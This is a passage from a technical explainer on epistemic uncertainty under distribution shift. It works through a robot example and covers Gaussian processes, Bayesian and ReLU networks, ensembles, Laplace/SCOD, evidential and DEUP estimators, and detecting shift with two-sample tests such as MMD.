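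In the last row, the true response includes an extra term, $0.01(x^3 - x)$. This term is zero at +1 and −1, where the training data lie, so no number of observations there could reveal it. At $x = 10$ it adds 9.9, or 99 standard deviations. Not knowing about this term is also epistemic uncertainty, but the formula covers only uncertainty about $a$.

### Directions the data never cover

More data don't reduce uncertainty everywhere. Suppose the response also depends on the gradient of the floor, $z$, so that $y = ax + bz + \varepsilon$, with the same prior for $b$ as for $a$. If all the training runs took place on level floors, $z$ was always 0 and the data contain no information about $b$. The epistemic variance is then

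$$\frac{x^2}{1+n} + z^2$$

After 9,999 observations, the model's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a command of 10 on a level floor and 1 for a command of 1 on a ramp with $z = 1$. The ramp prediction is ten times as uncertain, even though its input is only 1 unit from the nearest training input and the level-floor input is 9 units away. More driving on level floors would not reduce the uncertainty on the ramp.

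*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version for linear models. If the training inputs all lie in a flat subspace, moving an input off it by a perpendicular vector $v$ changes the prediction by $w^\top v$, where the weights $w$ still follow their prior along $v$. With a prior covariance of $\Sigma_0$, this adds a variance of $v^\top \Sigma_0 v$, which is the $z^2$ in the robot example. The prior that the engineer chose before collecting any data therefore determines the size of the uncertainty on a ramp.

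### Gaussian processes and the choice of kernel

A Gaussian process places a prior on whole functions instead of on a slope. It treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ sets the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

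which makes the values at nearby inputs similar. The length scale $\ell$ sets how far that similarity reaches. Given one noise-free observation, the variance at a distance $d$ from it is

$$1 - k(d)^2 = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

With $\ell = 1$, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. People usually expect epistemic uncertainty to grow with distance like this, but the growth comes from the kernel, which the engineer chose before seeing any data. If $\ell$ were 10, the variance at a distance of 3 would be 0.09. If the engineer believed the function repeats every 3 units and chose a periodic kernel, the variance there would be exactly zero, because the function would have to return to the value already observed.

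Adding data also has a more local effect than in the linear model. Repeating the noise-free observation has no effect. With $\ell = 1$, adding a second observation one unit to the left of the first reduces the variance one unit to the right of the first from 0.63 to 0.55, but barely changes it three units to the right.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain why the RBF kernel suits OOD detection. For any Gaussian process, the variance at a new input $x_*$ has the form

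$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs and on $x_*$. With an RBF kernel, the first term is the same everywhere. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which measures how crowded a region is by adding up a small bump centred on each data point. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. The analogy needs both a constant first term and a kernel that measures closeness. The robot model with one slope is also a Gaussian process, with kernel $xx'$, and it has neither property. Its prior variance is $x^2$, which is why the uncertainty vanishes at 0.

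A prior that improves predictions can make uncertainty less useful for detecting shift. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029), though the error bars on both were wide. However, its uncertainty no longer reflected where the training data lay. Low uncertainty far from the training data is correct if the periodic pattern continues there.

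Engineers often fit the kernel's settings to the training data, so these data can change the uncertainty even at points far from them. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, trained a Gaussian process classifier on between 250 and 10,000 points from two overlapping classes. Its uncertainty was higher outside the training data than inside, but the uncertainty outside fell as the training set grew. They attribute the fall to the kernel's overall variance, which the fitting procedure set lower when it had more data.

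### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and averages its predictions over that distribution. Engineers usually choose a prior over the weights, which together with the network's architecture determines the prior over functions. D'Angelo and Henning question the common assumption that accurate Bayesian inference is enough to make such a network uncertain about OOD inputs. In their example, a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data identify the right one, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even outside the training distribution.

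Real networks allow far more functions, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and allow an exact calculation for regression. They used two clusters of points as training data and the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The uncertainty didn't follow the clusters the way it did with an RBF kernel. The prior variance of a ReLU network grows with the size of the input, as in the one-slope model, and they found no clear relation between its kernel and distance. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly when they sampled the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. Replacing ReLU with a cosine activation function gave nearly the same uncertainty as the RBF kernel, so the difference came from the architecture.

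In one experiment, infinitely wide ReLU networks learned to separate pairs of handwritten digits. One digit from the test set had much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing, although the network was trained only on digits. These were the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain item of clothing, so the comparison shows that the two ranges of uncertainty overlap but gives little information about the typical case.

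Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging over weights can also make predictions worse after a shift. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edge of the image are always black, or zero. The weights attached to them never affect the training predictions, so they still follow their prior after training, like the robot's coefficient $b$ on level floors. When noise makes those pixels nonzero, the network multiplies them by random weights.

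In a linear model, these random contributions would average to zero and affect only the uncertainty. In a ReLU network, they don't average to zero because ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's only active input is an edge pixel of brightness $p$ and its weight has a standard normal distribution, its average output is about $0.4p$. Ordinary training avoids this problem because it uses a single set of weights, and a penalty on large weights pushes the unused ones towards zero.

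Bayesian networks can be much less accurate than ordinarily trained ones under distribution shift. On pixelated photographs at the highest level of corruption, a Bayesian network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 44% correctly, against 69% for the same architecture with ordinary training, although the Bayesian network was over five percentage points better on uncorrupted images. On digits with added noise, a small network classified 43.2% correctly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% with ordinary training. A cruder approximation that treats each weight as independent reached 62.5%, partly because it can't represent the relationships between weights that leave some combinations at their prior. *CLEAR* (2025) similarly notes that approximations can outperform exact Bayesian calculation when the prior is poor.

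Izmailov and colleagues' remedy is a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. The equivalent in the robot example would be to give $b$ a prior variance of 0.0001 instead of 1, because the gradient never varied in training. The standard deviation on the ramp would then fall from 1 to 0.014. Ignoring an input that never varied is sensible for the blank edge of an image, but here it would remove the warning when the robot needed it. Both priors fit the training data equally well, so the data give no basis for choosing between them.

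### ReLU classifiers far from the data

Classifiers have an additional problem because they convert unbounded scores into probabilities. Suppose an ensemble has two members whose log-odds for "yes" are $0.5x$ and $0.8x$. At $x = 2$ they give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.83. At $x = 20$ their log-odds are 10 and 16, further apart than before, but both probabilities exceed 0.9999. If these scores were predictions of a continuous quantity, their variance would be 9, but because the members are classifiers with nearly identical probabilities, their mutual information is close to zero.

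Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that four common uncertainty measures approach fixed values as one input feature of a ReLU network grows without limit. The measures are the highest class probability, the variance between ensemble members, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is a linear function within each, so the growing input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the scores change at a constant rate, and the output of the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, approaches a fixed value. Hein and colleagues had proved in 2019 that a single ReLU network puts nearly all its probability on one class far from the data.

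A fixed level of uncertainty can still be high. If the second member's log-odds were $-0.8x$, the two members would settle on opposite answers, and the mutual information would approach its maximum of 1 bit. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance. It also assumes that every feature affects every score in the final region, which fails when a class boundary runs parallel to the direction of travel. In Ulmer and Cinà's two-dimensional illustration, about 6% of the plotted points violated this assumption. An ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one.

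Grefsrud and colleagues obtained results that fit the theorem. They placed test points 700 to 1,000 units from the centre, while nearly all the training data lay within about 30 units. All four of their neural network methods, including an ordinary ensemble, gave these points uncertainty close to zero, whether trained on 250 points or 10,000. The data were synthetic, with two classes and only two features, and they warn against generalising beyond their datasets.

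#### Why images can behave differently

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a camera image can't move arbitrarily far along one feature. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that networks with many inputs often become less confident as their inputs become less familiar. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions tended to drift towards the answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same answer for every input. For a classifier, this answer is the frequency of each class in the training data.

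Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the signals inside the network. Unfamiliar images match the learned features poorly, so they produce weaker signals in the later layers, and the network's fixed bias terms increasingly determine the output. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem concerns inputs that produce ever stronger signals, so the two findings are compatible. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

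Lower confidence does not necessarily mean higher epistemic uncertainty. If every member of an ensemble drifts to the same 50–50 answer, the entropy formula counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Drift can also raise confidence. If only 1% of a detector's training images contain a pedestrian, the constant answer it drifts toward is "no pedestrian" with a probability of 0.99, so the drift would make it more confident on dark images.

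### Building in uncertainty away from the data

Recent work tries to restore the link between distance from the training data and uncertainty by choosing the prior over functions directly. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble. Each member learns to cancel its random function at the training points. The members still differ wherever the data don't determine how to cancel these functions, and that difference serves as the uncertainty estimate.

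The choice of random function mattered a great deal. On a regression problem with clusters of training points, random ReLU networks and an ordinary ensemble both left almost no uncertainty in the gaps between clusters. The random ReLU networks were close to straight lines across the whole range, so cancelling them at the clusters largely cancelled them in between. The one-slope model fails at a command of 0 for a similar reason. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead used random sums of cosines that imitate an RBF kernel, uncertainty remained in the gaps and grew with distance from the data. They recommend this kernel only where straight-line distance is a meaningful measure of similarity, and the engineer must still choose a length scale.

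*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) places the prior on the data distribution instead of on the network's weights. The method mixes the real observations with a base distribution that represents what other data might look like, then trains networks on samples from the mixture. It aims to keep the networks uncertain where there are no observations, including in the gaps between clusters, where common approximations to Bayesian networks often underestimate uncertainty. What the networks learn about a gap depends on the base distribution, so here too the engineer has to make assumptions about regions without data.

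### When the two rise together

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of epistemic uncertainty rising with distribution shift. A network trained on 1,024 inputs between −0.1 and 0.6 had an epistemic range 1.90 times as wide on a test region reaching up to 1.5 as near the middle of the training data. A compressed network with about a third as many parameters had a similar ratio, but its uncertainty outside the training range was nearly twice as large (0.094 against 0.048). The increase indicated the shift in both networks, but the absolute level of uncertainty depended on the network.

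A distribution shift raises epistemic uncertainty only if it changes the inputs and the functions that remain plausible after training disagree at the new inputs. If only the rule relating inputs to outputs changes, the uncertainty stays the same until the model learns from new outcomes, and even then a model that assumes a fixed rule may become more confident. The plausible functions will disagree if the shift moves the inputs in a direction that the training data did not constrain and the prior lets the function vary enough over that distance. Under an RBF kernel, a shift of half a length scale raises the variance to only 0.22, so if the length scale is too long for the true function, the variance will stay low under shifts that matter.

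The uncertainty score has to preserve this disagreement, which softmax can erase. There must also be enough training data to make uncertainty low on familiar inputs, or it will differ little between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Finally, the model's measure of distance has to match the changes that affect its predictions. This is hard to achieve for images, because nightfall alters almost every pixel while a pedestrian stepping into the road alters only a few. D'Angelo and Henning add that a Gaussian process's uncertainty is likely to stop resembling the density of its data as the number of inputs grows.

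D'Angelo and Henning suggest a way to check a model without guessing which shifts it will meet. An engineer generates inputs at random, keeps mostly those to which the model assigns low uncertainty, and compares them with the training data. If low uncertainty reliably indicates familiar conditions, the two sets should look alike. The one-slope robot model would fail this check because the sample would cluster around a command of 0.

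## How is epistemic uncertainty estimated, and what does each method leave out?

The one-slope robot model has an exact formula for its epistemic uncertainty, but engineers have to approximate the uncertainty of a network with millions of weights. Some methods produce several plausible networks and measure how much their predictions differ, while others attach an uncertainty score to a single network. The methods vary widely in the computing resources they need, and each leaves out some of the reasons why a prediction can be wrong.

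### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in the random seed, which sets each network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Training and running ten members takes about ten times as much computation as one network. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that this usually limits ensembles to five to ten members. An ensemble this small can easily miss less common predictions that are consistent with the data.

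Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step to reduce overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the outputs as if they came from different ensemble members. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) switched off half the hidden units at random and made 30 passes per input. Training takes no more computation than usual, but 30 passes may be too slow for a robot that has to react within milliseconds. All the variation between outputs comes from one set of trained weights, and the amount depends on a dropout rate the engineer chose.

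### The Laplace approximation and SCOD

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network and represents the plausible weights by a Gaussian centred on the trained values. The Gaussian is wider in directions where a small change in the weights has less effect on the fit to the training data. A prediction is uncertain if it changes when the weights move in the wide directions.

The matrix that describes this curvature is difficult to work with because it has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries. Engineers often simplify it by ignoring the interactions between layers. They then usually sample weights from the Gaussian and run the network once for each sample.

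SCOD, which Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed, avoids both the full matrix and the sampling. Before deployment, one pass over the training data builds a compressed random summary of the curvature, called a sketch. From the sketch, SCOD extracts the $k$ directions $u_i$ in weight space that most affect the training predictions, each with a strength $\lambda_i$. For a new input, it computes the gradient $g$ of the network's output with respect to the weights, and removes most of what lies along those directions. For a network with one output and noise of variance 1, the score is

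$$\mathrm{Unc}(x) = \epsilon^2\left[\|g\|^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + 1/(2n\epsilon^2)}\,(u_i^\top g)^2\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\epsilon$ is the prior standard deviation of each weight.

For the robot trained on level floors, the model is $y = ax + bz + \varepsilon$, so the gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(x, z)$. Every training gradient was $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, so they all lie along one direction. A command of 10 on a level floor has the gradient $(10, 0)$, which lies entirely along that direction, so after 9,999 observations almost none of its squared length of 100 remains in the score. A command of 1 on the ramp has the gradient $(1, 1)$. No training gradient had a second component, so the ramp's contribution is not reduced, and with $\epsilon = 1$ the score is about 1.

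Keeping only $k$ directions can only raise the score, because each missing direction reduces the amount subtracted. Sharma and colleagues consider overestimating the score safer than underestimating it. In one test, they trained a network on images from a camera on an aircraft's wing on clear mornings, and the OOD images came from other times of day and other weather. Across six datasets, SCOD often matched or beat a five-member ensemble at detecting OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SCOD did worse than the entropy of the network's prediction until the researchers restricted SCOD to the last layers.

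Laplace methods account only for small changes around one set of weights, so they leave out very different networks that fit the data just as well. An ensemble may include some of those networks.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible predictions in a single pass. Malinin and Gales's Prior Network is an early example, and many later versions need no OOD examples in training. In 2024, Shen, Ryu and colleagues, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several widely used versions for classification learn. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, training drives the Dirichlet parameters for input $x$ towards

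$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_0 + \nu\, p(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is usually 1 for every class and $\nu$ is a setting chosen by the engineer. The number of training examples appears nowhere in this target.

Suppose three classes are equally likely for some input. The true aleatoric uncertainty is then 1.58 bits, and a network that has reached its target has nothing left to learn. Yet the estimates still depend on $\nu$:

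| Setting $\nu$ | Dirichlet parameters | Aleatoric estimate (bits) | Epistemic estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4, 4, 4 | 1.47 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 34, 34, 34 | 1.57 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more training data while the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. By contrast, Jain and Bates (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that a Bayesian classifier's mutual information shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, when the model family contains the true model.

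Evidential networks can be good at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs even though their uncertainty estimates don't reflect the amount of training data. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the networks' resemblance to energy-based detectors, which learn to give familiar inputs a large total score and unfamiliar ones a small score. To tie the estimates to the amount of data, they trained several networks on different random subsets and then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This method was among the best of the nine they compared at detecting OOD inputs and at flagging wrong predictions. It still needs only one forward pass per prediction, but it requires training several networks first.

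### A test against simulated uncertainty

No dataset comes with the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers often judge an estimator by how well it detects OOD inputs. This mixes the quality of the estimate with the choice of shift. Jiménez and colleagues instead simulated the whole process of collecting data and training. They used the function

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, x^4)$$

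with $x$ between 0 and 1. Below about 0.4 the curve oscillates rapidly and has little noise. Above 0.4 it is smooth and noisy. A good estimator should therefore give high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

They drew 20 datasets from this process and trained 10 networks with different random starts on each. The spread of the 200 predictions at each input is their reference distribution, and its variance has two parts:

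$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\hat y \mid \mathcal D)\big]}_{\text{training randomness}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\hat y \mid \mathcal D]\big)}_{\text{choice of dataset}}$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\gamma$ the random seed. Jiménez and colleagues compared this reference variance with the variance of a 10-member deep ensemble. The ensemble's members all share one dataset, so its variance can capture only training randomness. Its estimates were lower than the reference variance, but came much closer when the researchers removed the part of the reference due to the choice of dataset.

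They ran other estimators on the same problem. The table gives averages over the test inputs for training sets of 100 and 500 points. "Noise error" is the average gap between the estimated and true standard deviation of the noise.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Noise error, 100 points | Noise error, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
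| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.239 | 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.334 | 0.163 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.800 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 7.870 | 1.936 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.751 | 0.967 |

With 100 points, the ensemble's average variance was about a sixth of the reference. The ensemble misses the variance that comes from which dataset was drawn. That can't account for the whole gap, because training randomness contributed more variance at almost every input, so the ensemble probably underestimated training randomness too. A bootstrap ensemble, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, should capture some of the dataset variance, but its estimate was just as low. Evidential regression matched the reference variance with 500 points,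 but its noise estimate got worse with more data.

Jain and Bates measured the variation that ordinary ensembles miss, which comes from the choice of training dataset, on four classification tasks with real data. They gave the training examples random weights to imitate drawing new datasets, and trained an ensemble on each weighted version. Variation from the dataset was 0.21 times as large as variation from training randomness on CIFAR-10, 0.42 times on news articles, 0.50 times on the photograph collection ImageNet and 0.55 times on a set of only 900 skin images. Ordinary ensembles captured between 83% and 94% of the variation from training randomness. These figures suggest that an ensemble captures very roughly half to three-quarters of the total variation, and usually misses the smaller share.

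#### Bias counted as noise

Variation between networks doesn't include errors that they all share. Suppose a robot's average speed after a braking command is 3 metres per second, with a noise variance of 0.04, but every member of an ensemble predicts 2.5. The members agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero. The error instead ends up in the aleatoric estimate, because a network that learns its own noise level from the data can't distinguish random scatter from its own mistakes. On average it learns

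$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the true average and $\hat f$ the prediction. In this example the result is $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$, about seven times the true noise.

Jiménez and colleagues saw this on the left side of their test function. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, estimated high aleatoric uncertainty where there was almost no noise, and estimated low epistemic uncertainty where its predictions were wrong. Its average bias fell from 0.147 with 100 points to 0.100 with 500. The square root of its epistemic variance fell from about 0.08 to 0.06, and was smaller than the bias at both sizes.

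Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be reduced, checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and using several kinds of estimator. The lower-bound advice suits ensembles and dropout, but not the Laplace approximation or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in this test. With 100 data points, the Laplace variance was about 100 times the reference, which they attribute to the method's difficulty in learning the function. The reference also doesn't include distribution shift, because all 20 datasets came from the same process. An estimator that matched it perfectly could still be far too confident about a car with worn brakes.

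### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, propose an estimator that does include bias. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the expected loss of the prediction $f(x)$ minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f, x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x)) \mid x\big] - A(x)$$

The term $A(x)$ is the aleatoric part. For squared error, the excess risk is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average. In the braking example, the excess risk is 0.25.

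An engineer can estimate epistemic uncertainty by recording the main model's errors on data it wasn't trained on, then training a second model to predict the size of the error from the input. Subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted error leaves the epistemic part. The method requires one extra model, one extra pass per prediction and, for a fixed dataset, some held-out data.

In the braking example, the second model would learn an expected squared error of 0.29. Subtracting the true noise of 0.04 gives the correct 0.25. Subtracting the main network's own noise estimate would give zero, because that estimate already includes the bias. The noise estimate therefore has to come from another source, such as repeated measurements under the same conditions. If no such estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues use the whole predicted error as an upper bound.

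"Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" (DEUP) illustrates the benefit of learning from a model's errors with a Gaussian process trained on two stretches of a curve with a gap between them. The model's uncertainty in the gap was too small to cover the true function. Training on five more points brought its standard deviation close to zero everywhere, with no sign that the earlier estimate had been wrong. DEUP used the first model's errors to learn to turn its small variances into larger, more realistic estimates.

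When a system keeps collecting data and retraining, recorded errors go out of date because the main model usually improves on an input after training on it. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model the density of the training data near $x$ and the variance of the main model's prediction as extra inputs. They also argue that DEUP can learn about moderately shifted inputs if the system collects outcomes for them.

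It can't do so without those outcomes. The robot model's missing term is zero at the training commands, so a second model trained on the errors there would learn no bias and have no basis for predicting the error of 9.9 at a command of 10.

### Collapse in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath found that estimated epistemic uncertainty can fall as networks get larger, although a larger network can fit the same data in more ways and so might be expected to be more uncertain. They trained ensembles of 10 networks, and single networks with dropout, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, varying the width of the networks and the amount of data. On the digits, uncertainty fell as the networks grew wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on little data, which should have been the most uncertain.

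Network size and the number of training images also affected OOD detection. Wide networks trained on many CIFAR-10 images assigned higher uncertainty to pictures from another dataset, as expected. With wide networks and few images, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so unfamiliar pictures tended to have lower uncertainty than familiar ones. The same happened with small networks and many images, a result for which Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation.

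Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network itself acts like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. Suppose individual networks' speed predictions have a variance of 0.25. If each member of an ensemble is the average of 16 such networks, the variance between members drops to about 0.016 without any new data, because most of the disagreement is now hidden inside the members.

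Kirsch demonstrated this effect with explicit averages by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, mutual information between groups fell sharply on unfamiliar images of house numbers, and OOD detection became slightly worse. The evidence for single wide networks is less direct. Kirsch extracted 10 different sub-networks from one wide network trained on digits, and their disagreement recovered much of the mutual information of a real ensemble. Kirsch acknowledges that this result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

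Kirsch also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all random starts are supposed to lead to the same final function. That requires the networks to begin with nearly the same function. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the theory in which the final prediction still depends on the network's random initial function, so members can disagree away from the data however wide they are, and width does not inevitably cause collapse.

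A model's uncertainty estimates can fall without making it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Kirsch's tests on digits, wider networks had lower mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the AUROC improved slightly because unfamiliar images still tended to rank above familiar ones. A controller that brakes when uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold also depends on the level of uncertainty, so its engineers would need to choose a new threshold after changing the network's size.

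### Why the two estimates move together

The two parts of the entropy formula usually rise and fall together, even though they are meant to separate two causes of uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the formula to 12 methods on ImageNet, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace and evidential networks, and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. If an engineer planned to collect more data for images with high epistemic uncertainty and add a sensor for those with high aleatoric uncertainty, the two groups would contain mostly the same images.

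Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so networks have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They found a much lower correlation, 0.15, between two separate scores, Mahalanobis distance in the network's features and the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction.

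Wimmer and colleagues argue that the formula itself is a likely source of error. Suppose a learner facing a yes/no question considers every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 equally plausible, a common way to represent complete ignorance. Total uncertainty is 1 bit, which the formula divides into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The 0.72 bits is an average over the probabilities the learner considers, and the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The formula assigns the full 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty to an ensemble split evenly between members certain of "yes" and members certain of "no", although that ensemble has ruled out every probability in between.

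This could help explain the correlations. Both estimates rise as a learner goes from near-certainty to complete ignorance, even if the outcome's randomness stays the same. Kirsch still defends mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, citing its record in choosing which data to collect. That use only requires ranking inputs sensibly, which is less demanding than cleanly separating the causes of uncertainty.

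### Estimators that already measure distance

Some methods train one network instead of several and include an input's distance from the training data in the uncertainty score. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures how close an input's learned features are to a central point for each class. The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a probability density to the features of the training data.

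Distance-based methods work only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs features unlike those of the training data. SNGP and DDU therefore limit how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps networks with shortcut connections keep the features of different inputs distinct. Jiménez and colleagues note that distance-based scores capture some distributional uncertainty but not systematic bias.

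Distance can enter an ensemble's score as well, although nobody puts it there deliberately. For infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting functions, Zanger and colleagues give the variance of an infinite ensemble as

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

where $X$ is the set of training inputs and $\Theta$ measures how similar the network's gradients are at two inputs. The formula has the same shape as the variance of a Gaussian process, a prior term minus a term for similarity to the training data. Their method trains one network to predict the similarity term, so it needs no ensemble, and it can use unlabelled images from a new setting to improve its estimates there. On small image datasets it matched and sometimes beat real ensembles at detecting shift. The theory holds $\Theta$ fixed during training, whereas real networks change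 their features as they learn, so the formula is only a guide to how practical ensembles behave.

| Estimator | How distance from the training data enters the score |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout | Only indirectly, when predictions disagree more on unfamiliar inputs |
| Laplace approximation, SCOD | Through a comparison of the new input's gradient with the training gradients |
| Evidential network | In some versions, through OOD training examples or an estimated density |
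| DUQ, SNGP, DDU | Directly, through distance or density in the learned features |
| DEUP | Only if the engineer supplies density as an extra input |

The DUQ and DDU scores include a shift detector by design, so their success at detecting a shift is weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty in general reveals shift. Success by an ordinary ensemble is stronger evidence.

Even a built-in measure of distance doesn't guarantee good detection. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. Mahalanobis distance came first, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

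## How is distribution shift detected?

Detecting distribution shift can mean judging a single input, such as one camera frame, or judging whether a stream of inputs has changed. A warning about one frame is a reason for a car to slow down immediately, while a change in the whole stream is a reason for the car's makers to withdraw the model and retrain it. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) draws this distinction.

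Suppose the average brightness of a car's camera frames falls by 0.2 standard deviations. A detector that flags the darkest 5% of training frames would flag 7.4% of the new ones, so a single frame is almost no evidence of the shift. The average of 400 independent frames has a standard deviation only $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$ times that of a single frame, so the same fall gives a z-score of 4, which would almost never happen by chance. But averaging can hide a single abnormal frame. A frame that is 10 standard deviations too dark is obvious by itself, but it moves the average of 400 frames by only 0.025 standard deviations, for a z-score of 0.5.

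But consecutive video frames aren't independent. At 30 frames a second, 400 frames cover about 13 seconds of road. If each frame's brightness has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily with time, those 400 frames contain as much information about the average as 21 independent ones. The z-score for the shift is then about 0.9. Using the formula for independent frames would trigger an alarm in every long underpass. Sampling frames far apart, or treating each drive as one observation, reduces the problem but makes detection slower.

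### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares a set of training inputs with a set of recent ones. For maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2007, the engineer chooses a kernel $k$ that is large for similar inputs, as in a Gaussian process. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the training distribution $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new distribution $Q$, then

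$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

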